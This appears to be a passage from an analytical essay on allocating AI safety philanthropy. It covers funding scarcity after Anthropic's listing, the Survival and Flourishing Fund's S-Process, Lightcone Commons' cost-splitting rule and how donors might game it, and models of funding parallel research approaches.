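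The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft presented by two members of the House of Representatives in June 2026, would involve most of these categories. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, give money to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and override many other state AI laws. A budget estimate would count a promise of future money for the centre as spending that depends on a later vote. It would list the developers' duties as a private-sector mandate and the override as a mandate on the states, although complying with the override might cost the states almost nothing. The bill could therefore pass and still leave the centre short of money if Congress never holds the later vote.

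### How donors mark organisations that don't need money

Private donors have started to make a similar distinction, though much less formally. One donor's public ranking of AI safety organisations has a category for those that are good but not held back by funding, which includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Other categories are for organisations that the donor would support with more money, or with a lot more. Unlike an ordinary ranking, this shows readers that a missing donation doesn't mean the donor thinks badly of an organisation.

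*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) offers a longer list of organisations, which readers can sort by how much funding each one needs. It draws on Zvi's experience as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he had trouble finding applications worth supporting. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many of the good applicants were growing beyond what the fund could afford.

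Such lists depend heavily on organisations' own accounts of themselves, and few charities will tell a donor that they need no more money. Zvi also warns that he didn't have time to investigate all the promising applications seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. A "funding needed" column helps donors find candidates, but it can't show that an organisation would use more money well.

### Whether money is scarce in late 2026

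Anthropic's stock-market listing has changed the argument about money. The company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, to charity. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

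80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026. If an eighth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive that much every year. Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, predicted a similar increase in his 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*. He estimated that the world was spending between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe, and he expected safety budgets to grow with the industry even if that ratio never improved.

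An eighth is only an illustration, and most of the money hasn't arrived. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders have so far only pledged theirs. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for some of the money. A historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL said that few technology executives have given away everything they promised.

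The evidence that people are scarcer than money comes largely from those trying to hire them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. He expects them to be directing a total of $1 billion a year soon, which would make each responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, also says there aren't enough grantmakers. In another recruiting post, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a member of Coefficient's staff rejects the idea that the job consists of sorting proposals and getting the borderline ones right.

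An organisation that is recruiting has an obvious reason to say that recruits are valuable. Coefficient's decision to close an open call is better evidence, because Coefficient gave something up by closing it. The decision suggests that the largest funder runs out of staff time before it runs out of money. Money can relieve this shortage by paying for salaries and training, but only slowly, because a new grantmaker needs time to learn which research is good.

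The claim that money is plentiful is weakest for policy advocacy. Michael Dickens reviewed part of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities and argued that advocacy was badly short of funds. The group's summary of his review puts spending on getting safety policies adopted at less than 10% of spending on research. Dickens says he had no background in policy and hadn't seriously tried to estimate the amounts himself. He also wrote the review before most of the recent growth of Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. And a small share of spending doesn't by itself show that advocacy could use more money, because there may be few people able to do the work.

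Leicht thinks Washington is roughly in this position. In July 2026 he counted only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups there. Most used similar tactics, and few were ready to handle the coming money. New donors could either overload these groups or give nothing. He fears that giving large sums visibly through so few groups would provoke opponents, and notes that heavy industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He thinks more money could make things worse unless other organisations are set up first, which would take both founders and early funding.

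Election law does create a shortage of money for candidates. American charities may not support them at all, and an individual, however rich, can give a federal candidate only $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Independent political committees can take unlimited sums, but they can't give the money to the candidate. Astral Codex Ten's advice that small donors look at candidates and partisan groups follows fairly directly from these rules, even if it is right that billionaires have funded most of the obvious options.

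The case that small projects lack money is weaker than it was, though some gaps remain. *Open Thread 441*, a July 2026 post on the same blog, announced a $1 million round from the platform grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The round could fund between 20 and 200 projects, but it is less than a third of 1% of what Coefficient committed the following month. Founders with larger plans can now apply to Coefficient's Project Tailwind for early funding, so the projects most likely to miss out are probably those too small to justify a large funder's time, as in the example of the foundation with 100 days.

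All of this could change if AI companies lost most of their value. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that the valuations or revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will fall drastically, say by 80%, within two years. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy meeting in October and published them in November with comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave a 10% chance, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are quick opinions, and Chen leaves the question open.

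A 10% chance of an 80% fall lowers the expected value of the shares by only 8%. The greater danger is that the funders would all lose money together. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation all have much of their wealth tied to AI, so an organisation with five of these donors could lose funding from all of them at once. Stan makes a related point about independence, which is that groups such as Redwood investigate AI companies, but the next wave of money for such groups depends on what those companies are worth.

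The founders' pledges would still be worth about $22 billion after an 80% fall, more than four times everything that philanthropists had given to AI safety by mid-2026. The field could still be short of money, depending on how much of that the founders gave to AI safety and how soon. One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash might not matter much, because funding would be less useful if AI had slowed down. That holds if the companies crash because the technology disappoints. But in Chen's own example, a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of another company's model, and the danger could then be as great as before, with much of the money to reduce it gone.

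## The case for separate rankings with shared costs

Two donors can fund the same research group without agreeing about AI. One may think the group does the best technical work in the field, while the other mainly wants to keep its founder from joining an AI company. The third view of how funders should choose holds that they don't need to resolve this disagreement. Each funder states its own ranking, and a rule determines who pays for what. The funders share the work of assessing applicants and the cost of any project that more than one of them wants.

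Separate rankings are practical because nobody could make Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the British government follow one list. They also let individual donors use what they know. Zvi Mowshowitz advises people to give where they have local knowledge, especially when a large funder would struggle to fit the work into its mission statement. He adds that opportunities everyone can see are excellent probably have money already, so donors should wonder why a well-known project still needs money. If funders had to agree on every item, a donor who had worked with an obscure researcher for years would first have to convince people who had never met the researcher.

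### Diminishing returns

The ratio rule for a single list assumed constant returns, but most organisations can use their first dollars better than their last. A *marginal value function* shows the value of giving a project one more dollar at each level of funding it might already have. That value usually falls as funding rises.

Suppose a funder has $400,000 and three applicants. The first dollar given to Alpha is worth 10 points, to Beta 8, and to Gamma 5. Every $50,000 an applicant receives lowers the value of its next dollar by one point.

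The funder should give Alpha the first $100,000, which brings the value of Alpha's next dollar down to 8 points, the same as Beta's. It should then divide the remaining $300,000 equally between the two. Alpha ends up with $250,000 and Beta with $150,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5 points. Gamma's next dollar is also worth 5 points, so if the funder found another $150,000, it should give each project $50,000.

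A dollar given to Alpha produces 7.5 points on average and a dollar given to Beta produces 6.5, for a total of 2.85 million points. Giving Alpha the whole $400,000 because it ranked first would produce only 2.4 million.

In symbols, let *mᵢ(x)* be the value of the next dollar to project *i* when it already has *x* dollars. The funder chooses the amounts *xᵢ* so that

*mᵢ(xᵢ) = λ* for every project it funds, and

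*mᵢ(0) ≤ λ* for every project it leaves out,

where *λ* is the value of the last dollar in its budget (5 in the example). If one funded project had a higher marginal value than another, the funder could do more good by moving a dollar towards it.

Marginal value functions make evaluators state how much money a project should get before another becomes the better choice, which a ranking like "Alpha, Beta, Gamma" doesn't show. The points are still somebody's judgement, and the functions don't make that judgement any more reliable.

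### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs Jaan Tallinn's money, uses these functions in a procedure called the S-Process. The S stands for simulation. In its announcement of grants from the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described a round that works roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, enter a marginal value function for each application.
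2. An algorithm simulates the grants. The evaluators take turns to distribute money, and on each turn the algorithm consults that evaluator's functions to find the best use for it.
3. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them, and update their functions. They can keep doing this until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder enters a function for each evaluator, which states how much the funder values letting that person direct the next dollar.
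5. The funder makes any final adjustments to the grants.

Taking turns produces different grants from averaging the scores. Suppose two evaluators, Maya and Tom, have $100,000 each to distribute among three projects. Each project can use up to $100,000, and its last dollar is worth as much as its first. Maya gives a theory project 10 points and a law clinic none. Tom does the reverse. Both give a training course 6. If they take turns, the theory project and the law clinic get $100,000 each and the course gets nothing. If they average their scores, the course ranks first with 6 and the other two tie at 5, so the course gets $100,000 and the other two split the remaining $100,000.

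The fund prefers the first result. It says it designed the system to support projects that excite at least one evaluator, and that the grants don't especially represent the group's average opinion.

The 2023 round had two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. They used the same evaluators but made very different grants. The institute contributed $365,000 to The Future Society's grant, and Tallinn contributed $11,000. SecureDNA was to receive $803,000 from Tallinn through the round and nothing from the institute. According to the published table, the institute supported only four organisations, all of which Tallinn also supported. Two funders could therefore share the work of assessment and still disagree about where most of their money should go.

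Tallinn was also the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme running at the same time with many of the same applicants. The organisers settled the Lightspeed amounts first and entered them into the S-Process to avoid accidentally funding the same need twice. Coordination was easier than it would be between two rival foundations because Tallinn provided most of the money for both programmes.

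### The 2025 round

Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, so that round mainly shows how the S-Process combines evaluators' views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, compared with an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Marginal value functions are useful when a budget grows this way because they already indicate how to allocate the extra money.

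Twelve evaluators took part. Six worked on a main track, and two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, had three each. The money did not follow the numbers of people:

| Track | Evaluators | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $1.8m | $0.6m |

In the S-Process, many people advise the funder, who decides how much weight to give each of them. The evaluators often assessed applications from outside their own track, so the table is weak evidence of how much Tallinn values freedom or fairness as causes. It more likely reflects how much he trusted particular evaluators and how much each of them found worth funding.

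The remaining $3.58 million came from a simulated evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It averaged everyone's functions, weighting each person equally. In the example of Maya and Tom, it would have supported the training course.

The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI seems to have benefited in much the same way. The synthetic evaluator directed only about a tenth of the round's money but accounted for $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. Perhaps several people liked FAR.AI but funded other favourites first. By contrast, about a third of the nearly 90 recommendations in the published table got all their money from a single track.

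In 2025 the fund also introduced *matching pledges*, which are promises to match outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a limit. For a $100,000 pledge to pay out in full, other donors must give $200,000 at a rate of 0.5, $100,000 at a rate of 1, or about $33,000 at a rate of 3. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on the S-Process.

Pledges made up $9.71 million of the recommendations, or 28%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the older AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1.607 million, but $1.392 million of that was a matching pledge that the institute could claim only by raising money elsewhere.

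The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted a pledge, to account for the good that the outside money would do. The boost is justified only if the pledge brings in new money. If an organisation's supporters would have donated $100,000 anyway, a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 1 adds only $100,000 to its budget, as an ordinary grant would, but the algorithm also credits the pledge with the supporters' donations. A boosted application can therefore displace a better one that asked for an ordinary grant.

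### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the S-Process to more funders. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, whose team helped develop the original software. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can take part, and funders see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money.

Each participant enters a *funding order*, which sets out the steps for distributing the money, as in the example of Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Evaluators list projects, and funders can list projects or evaluators. A funder might let one evaluator direct its first $300,000 and then divide the rest between that evaluator and another. If several people want to pay for the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

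Habryka has removed the special treatment of matching pledges. Evaluators now have to judge a pledge like any other evidence about an application. A commenter on the launch post, who had used a pledge at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, welcomed this because much matching money would have been given anyway. The commenter also pointed out that, without the change, Dustin Moskovitz's grants through Coefficient could count as a match for his own money on the new platform.

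Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform, with lower fees for those who give large amounts. A donor distributing $500,000 would normally pay $25,000, which is much less than the cost of employing a grantmaker. For comparison, the Lightspeed round paid five evaluators honorariums of $20,000 and probably took about eight months of staff time, according to a forum discussion titled *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*

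The platform also saves time. Habryka suggests that funders set aside about 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly, about 10 if they only have to decide which evaluators to trust, and perhaps two or three if they bring an evaluator they already trust. Eight funders who each relied on the platform's evaluators would spend 80 hours in total instead of 400. The field is short of grantmakers, so the time saved may be worth more than the saving in fees. Applicants benefit too, because the platform imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and funders can all read the same proposal.

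Evaluators must do more work, at least 40 to 50 hours when they start and another 20 to 30 each round. Their pay depends on how much money funders route through them, which encourages them to explain themselves well but also to appeal to rich donors, whose opinions may be wrong. Funders can check the evaluators' reasoning by reading their written assessments and watching them debate.

The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The July list of expected funders included:

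| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5m between them |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2m |
| Two smaller donors | About $0.3m between them |

These contributions total about $24 million, and the other funders' share is well above the $10 million that Tallinn asked for. The list was provisional, and funders could still leave. By mid-November the round's grants had been decided. Habryka hoped to hold a similar round every three months. Four rounds of $20 million would total $80 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so most of the field's money would still go through separate channels.

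Funders on a platform with separate rankings also have no common plan. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns applicants not to submit two proposals that they couldn't carry out together. If an organisation submitted one proposal to expand in London and another to move to California, different funders might pay for each, whereas a single board would pick one.

Funders also cannot veto each other's grants. Habryka chose this rule because he wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform. But it means that objections don't count against a grant when money is allocated. If one donor supports a political campaign and nine believe it will turn legislators against AI safety, the nine can argue with the donor and criticise the plan in writing, but they can't stop the donor from funding it. Vetoes would create the opposite problem, because the most cautious funder could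 block anything unusual.

### How the split works, and how to avoid paying

According to Lightcone Commons, investors like to be early because they get a larger stake for their money, while donors prefer to be last because they can spend their money on something else if others pay for a project first. The cost-splitting rule is supposed to make waiting less attractive, but it works only if funders say what they want.

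For example, suppose one funder, Ada, has a budget of $8 million and another, Ben, has $2 million. Ada wants a project to receive $100,000, and Ben wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Ada pays $80,000 and Ben pays $20,000. Only Ben wants the project to receive more, so he also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $70,000.

Now suppose that Ben leaves the project off his funding order. Ada has nobody to share the cost with and pays the whole $100,000. After the round, Ben quietly sends the project $50,000. The project has the same $150,000 as before, but Ben has saved $20,000 at Ada's expense.

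Ada could save even more. If she hides her interest and Ben is honest, he pays the full $150,000 and she pays nothing:

| | Ada pays | Ben pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $80,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Ben hides his interest and tops up later | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Ada hides her interest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

A funder who hides its interest saves its share of the part that both want. Of the $100,000, Ben would save $20,000 and Ada $80,000. The temptation to hide is therefore greatest for the largest funders, whom the platform needs most. If both hide, the project gets nothing until one of them gives in.

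Ben can also reduce his bill without hiding anything in particular. The split depends on how much each funder gives in the round, so if he put only $1 million through the platform and gave away the other $1 million himself, his share of the first $100,000 would fall from 20% to about 11%. He might have a good reason, such as an existing promise to another charity, and Ada would find it hard to tell whether he did or was just avoiding the cost.

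Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks the rule works well enough for funders to be honest. He was an evaluator in the first round, so he knows the system well but isn't a neutral judge of it. He accepts that people can game it a little, but says it would be obvious if they did, which would defeat the purpose of gaming it.

The platform's procedures give his argument some support. When one funder changes its budget or order, the others can respond, and the round closes only after every funder approves its own final grants. If Ada suspects Ben, she can cut her contribution back to $80,000. Funders who approve their grants and then fail to pay within two months face a permanent ban.

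However, Ben makes his later donation outside the round, and it looks just like a donation from somebody who has changed his mind. Ada would probably notice if he did this every three months, but she might not notice the first time. The rule looks fairly safe for funders like Tallinn and Moskovitz, who will meet again and care what the other thinks. It looks less safe for newly rich donors who might join a single round. Lightcone Commons calls the algorithm imperfect but "good enough", which seems a fair description while the funders are few and mostly know one another.

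### The objection to thinking only about the next dollar

More generally, Zvi thinks that funders who ask only what one more dollar will do reward organisations for putting their best work at risk.

Suppose an organisation has $1 million, an excellent research programme that costs $1 million a year, and plans for a $500,000 newsletter. If it sensibly spends its own money on the research, a donor who considers only what the next donation would fund sees a request for a newsletter and declines. If it spends $500,000 on the newsletter first, it can tell the same donor that half of the research programme will close without help. The donor then pays, and the organisation ends up with $500,000 more than if it had funded the research first.

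Zvi also objects to donors who insist on being the funder of last resort, giving only when a key project would otherwise be in trouble. He calls this "defecting", a term from game theory for gaining at the expense of people who cooperate. Such a donor can claim an impressive counterfactual effect for every grant, but only because other donors paid for the projects that weren't in trouble.

A defender of marginal value functions can reply that these functions describe every dollar a project might receive. The research programme is at the high end of the organisation's curve and the newsletter is at the low end. If funders share the whole curve, they all help pay for the research, and none of them has to wait for an emergency. Ada and Ben jointly fund the first $100,000 of their project in this way.

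This reply is convincing when an organisation starts each round with no money. But if evaluators count the $1 million in the bank as funding already received, they start further down the curve, and the careful organisation is again asking for money for a newsletter. Evaluators could ignore its savings, but then some money would go to organisations that don't need it. Zvi recommends some retrospective funding, in which donors reward good work after it is done. An organisation that expected this would have less reason to put its research at risk.

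Zvi's objection is about what organisations learn from how donors behave. Extra money for the newsletter is still worth less than extra money for the research, so the arithmetic of diminishing returns holds. A funder making a single grant can safely consider only what the next dollar would achieve, but one that makes grants every year also has to consider how applicants will behave next time.

### Using a fixed bar

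Some funders set a bar, the quality of a grant that would only just be worth making, and approve every application above it instead of ranking applicants against one another. This suits a fund that has to answer quickly, because it can decide on each application without waiting to see the others.

The Long-Term Future Fund has used a bar of this kind. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those it didn't reject immediately.

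In principle, a bar and a ranking can lead to the same grants. The bar should equal *λ*, the value of the last dollar in the budget. In the example of Alpha and Beta, a funder that set its bar at 5 points would also have given them $250,000 and $150,000. But the funder would have had to know the right bar before it saw all the applications. If it had set the bar at 4, it would have run out of money trying to spend $550,000. If it had set the bar at 7, it would have given away only $200,000.

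The Lightspeed round's bar was too low for its budget. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of applications that met the standard he had previously used at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He expected the round to distribute only $5 million to $10 million, and it eventually recommended $9.62 million. A funding order works better in this situation because evaluators can rank more projects than they expect to fund, then go down the list until the budget runs out.

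A bar works best when a funder can put a number on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reproduces an example from Coefficient's teams for global health and wellbeing, whose grants must produce 1,000 units of benefit for every dollar spent. By that standard, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law, ten years early, which implies that the earlier repeal would be worth about 170 billion units. Staff can dispute the estimate, but they know what they are estimating. An AI safety fund has no comparable unit that its evaluators accept, so its bar depends largely on the evaluators' memory of past grants.

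The Long-Term Future Fund now also takes part in shared rounds. It planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and its head, Caleb Parikh, signed up as an evaluator. A fund that joins can still use its own process to set its funding order. If the remaining projects fall below its bar, it can reduce its contribution before the round closes and keep the money for later.

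## The case for funders backing different approaches

Even when funders agree on which line of research is most promising, they can do better by not putting all their money into it. Supporters of the fourth view want some money to go to rival approaches, including ones that nearly everybody considers less likely to work. Many of them also think that independent funders would spread money this way better than a shared ranking would. The argument for funding a variety of approaches is old and fairly solid, but it doesn't by itself show that funders should set priorities independently.

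### Why pay for an approach that looks worse

In the 1950s the American air force had to choose between rival aircraft designs before anyone knew which would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research institute RAND, Nelson (1959) modelled when the air force should develop several designs at once. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961.

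The air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of turning out well, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes at once, it can finish a good one as long as at least one turns out well.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
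|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90m | 58 months |
| 2 | $88m | 51 months |
| 3 | $91m | 46 months |
| 4 | $96m | 44 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million but saves more than that by raising the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative: building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs only $80 million on average but takes 66 months. The main advantage of parallel work is therefore that it saves time. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has reason to pay for parallel work, while one who expects them in decades could try alignment methods in turn and learn from the failures.

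According to Nelson, parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Early alignment research meets these conditions reasonably well, though the condition about cheap prototypes fits two researchers with a new idea much better than an organisation costing $160 million.

The atomic bomb is Scherer's most famous case. In May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb and expected each to cost about $100 million. Officials had already changed their ranking of the methods more than once, and would do so again. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved unworkable and officials cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. The material for the Hiroshima bomb came from combining the other favourite, gaseous diffusion,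 with electromagnetic separation, which had ranked lower.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone rightly thinks X-rays are more likely to succeed, so everyone uses them. But only model-building can solve this particular molecule, so the community fails even though each chemist chose sensibly.

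Kitcher then imagines a ruler who can assign all *N* chemists. Suppose that *n* people using a method have a chance of success of

*s(n) = p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)*,

where *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited people and *k* is how quickly extra people help. If only one of the two methods can succeed, the ruler should divide the chemists whenever

*ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN*.

The chemists should all use the stronger method only if it is far more promising than its rival, or if there are so few chemists that the last to join would be nearly as useful as the first. In most other cases, the first few chemists on the weaker method add more than the last few on the stronger one.

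Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If the stronger method could use the entire workforce before its returns ran out, everyone should work on it. So a funder can spread money too thinly. If two research programmes each need $20 million before they produce anything, a funder with $20 million should choose one.

No ruler assigns scientists to methods, but Kitcher thinks that ambition can help spread them out. A chemist who wants a prize has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, offers a similar explanation of why science gives nearly all the credit to the first discoverer. He argues that this reward system divides effort efficiently when later successes add little benefit.

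These results depend on strong assumptions. Kitcher's model assumes that prize-seekers know each method's chances of success and how many people are using it. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes criticisms that he and Ryan Muldoon made of both models, whose conclusions can fail when two assumptions are changed slightly. Kitcher also found that when methods need a critical mass of researchers, a large community can get stuck on one because nobody gains by leaving alone. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once, as a funder can by paying for an entire team.

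Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the defence of the priority rule depends on findings that others can reproduce, yet the rule discourages researchers from trying to reproduce them. This is a serious problem for alignment research, where a method may appear to work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. A funder backing rival approaches would need to spend some of its money checking their results.

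### Dividing ten grants between two approaches

Suppose a funder can make ten equal grants. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound and approach B has a 40% chance, and the two are independent. A grant to a sound approach succeeds 30% of the time, and a grant to an unsound one always fails. Each grant to A therefore has an 18% chance of success and each grant to B has a 12% chance, so a list that ranked A first would be correct.

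If all ten grants go to A, the chance of at least one success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58%.

If A gets six grants and B gets four, the chance that all of A's grants fail is 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶), or 0.471, and the chance that all of B's fail is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or 0.696. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance that everything fails, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. No other split gives a higher chance, although seven and three or five and five come within a percentage point.

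For the funder who backs only A, the main risk is that A is unsound, and more grants to A can't reduce it. The tenth grant to A adds only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, while a first grant to B in its place would add five. B would deserve one of the ten grants even if its chance of being sound were only 6%.

Whether to fund B depends on the size of the budget. A funder that can make only three grants should give them all to A, and one that can make four should give the fourth to B.

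The result also depends on the goal. If every success were equally valuable, the funder should follow the ranking, because ten grants to A produce 1.8 successes on average, against 1.56 for the split. The case for variety therefore depends on Strevens's condition. That condition may hold for alignment, if one reliable way of controlling advanced AI would be enough. It holds less well for ordinary security improvements at AI companies, where a tenth improvement can still be useful.

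The approaches must also be able to fail separately. The table keeps the same probabilities and changes only how A and B are related:

| Relation between A and B | Ten grants to A | Six to A, four to B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them is sound | 58% | 83% |
| They are independent | 58% | 67% |
| B is sound only if A is | 58% | 57% |

If approach B can work only when approach A does, funding both instead of A alone doesn't raise the chance that at least one works, and it costs a little. Two alignment methods may look quite different and still share an assumption, for example that researchers can tell from a model's internal workings whether it is being deceptive. A funder who supports both is still exposed to the main risk, which is that the shared assumption is false.

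### What independent funders add

A single planner could make the six-four split. The UK AI Security Institute used one review process for the Alignment Project and selected work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Independent funders could do worse than a single planner. If ten donors each had one grant to make, accepted the figures above and ignored one another, they would all choose A, and their joint chance of success would be 58%. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* traces many of the benefits in models like Kitcher's to differences between the people in them. On that reasoning, having several funders helps only if they think differently.

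The main reason for wanting such differences is that somebody has to estimate the 60% and the 40%, and may get them badly wrong. Suppose a project is good but so unusual that any one funder has only a 20% chance of seeing its value. With six funders judging separately, the chance that at least one sees it is 74%. If all six follow the same adviser, it is still 20%. (A harmful project also finds a backer more easily when there are six separate judges.)

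Scherer argues that when an organisation runs several trials in parallel but favours certain broad technical approaches, the trials tend to hit the same targets and the average payoff falls. A planner who intends to back different approaches may therefore end up backing variations on one.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates how a central funder's selection method affects research. Each possible project is a point on a landscape, and its height represents the importance of what the project would find. Reviewers predict a proposal's value from earlier projects that resemble it. On large landscapes, this leads them to neglect unexplored areas, and a selection method with a random element finds significantly more of importance. The result gives funders reason to be wary of judging new ideas by their similarity to old ones. It doesn't show that several funders would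 choose better, because the simulation has only one.

Some evidence from real science suggests that separation helps. The essay *Centralization and Scientific Progress* explains how keeping some laboratories apart can stop one group's early mistake from misleading the others. It cites a large study of biomedical research by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, which found that centralised scientific communities were less likely to produce replicable results. The study concerns links between researchers, so it supports the case for independent funders only by analogy.

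Independence among funders also gives unpopular ideas a better chance of support. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory that they did. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable on the evidence of the time. Avin describes a similar disagreement about peer review. The philosopher Michael Polanyi defended it because it kept out cranks, even though it occasionally rejected a brilliant proposal. Donald Gillies thinks losing such proposals does much more harm than funding some implausible work.

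Finally, separate funders are less likely to fail at the same time. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, organisations with other donors could still ask them for support. Staff shortages create the same kind of risk. Coefficient Giving had plenty of money when it closed one of its open calls, but the closure left suitable applicants with one fewer place to apply.

### Hits-based giving and regranting

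A few projects often produce most of the benefit. In the samples that Scherer and a colleague studied, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits. Scherer illustrates what this means for a research budget with an imaginary dartboard of 100 possible payoffs, most of them small. Across 40 simulated boards, the average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest payoff on each board averaged about $335,000, nearly half of an average board's total value. The best plan was to throw at least 100 darts when each throw cost $4,000 or less, and often between 15 and 40 when it cost more.

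*Hits-based giving* applies this reasoning to philanthropy. The funder accepts that many grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few very large successes will more than make up for them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the funder best known for this approach. According to a funder profile by Manifund, the 2025 list of Coefficient's AI fund has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, an average of $1.7 million. Manifund also reports that Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. Someone with a strange idea therefore often has to come to its staff's attention to get funded.

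Manifund uses regrantors to make smaller and earlier bets. In its programme notes, Manifund links hits-based giving to regrantors deciding alone and answering for the quality of each grant. An unusual proposal has to convince only one person. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also argues from diminishing returns that many people's best $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A regrantor may know of a few excellent projects in one city or specialty that a foundation's staff would never hear about.

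The programme's best-known success is Timaeus, an alignment research group. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole programme's cost of $5.2 million.

That calculation appears in a fundraising appeal and rests on the value that Coefficient put on Resolution. It suggests that the regrantors spotted early what a much larger funder would later like, but not that the research has made AI safer. The counterfactual effect may also be fairly modest, since Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* says only that being first allowed Timaeus to start months earlier. Scherer's dart throwers, who choose at random, also have an occasional big success, so one among several hundred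 grants is weak evidence that the regrantors have good judgement.

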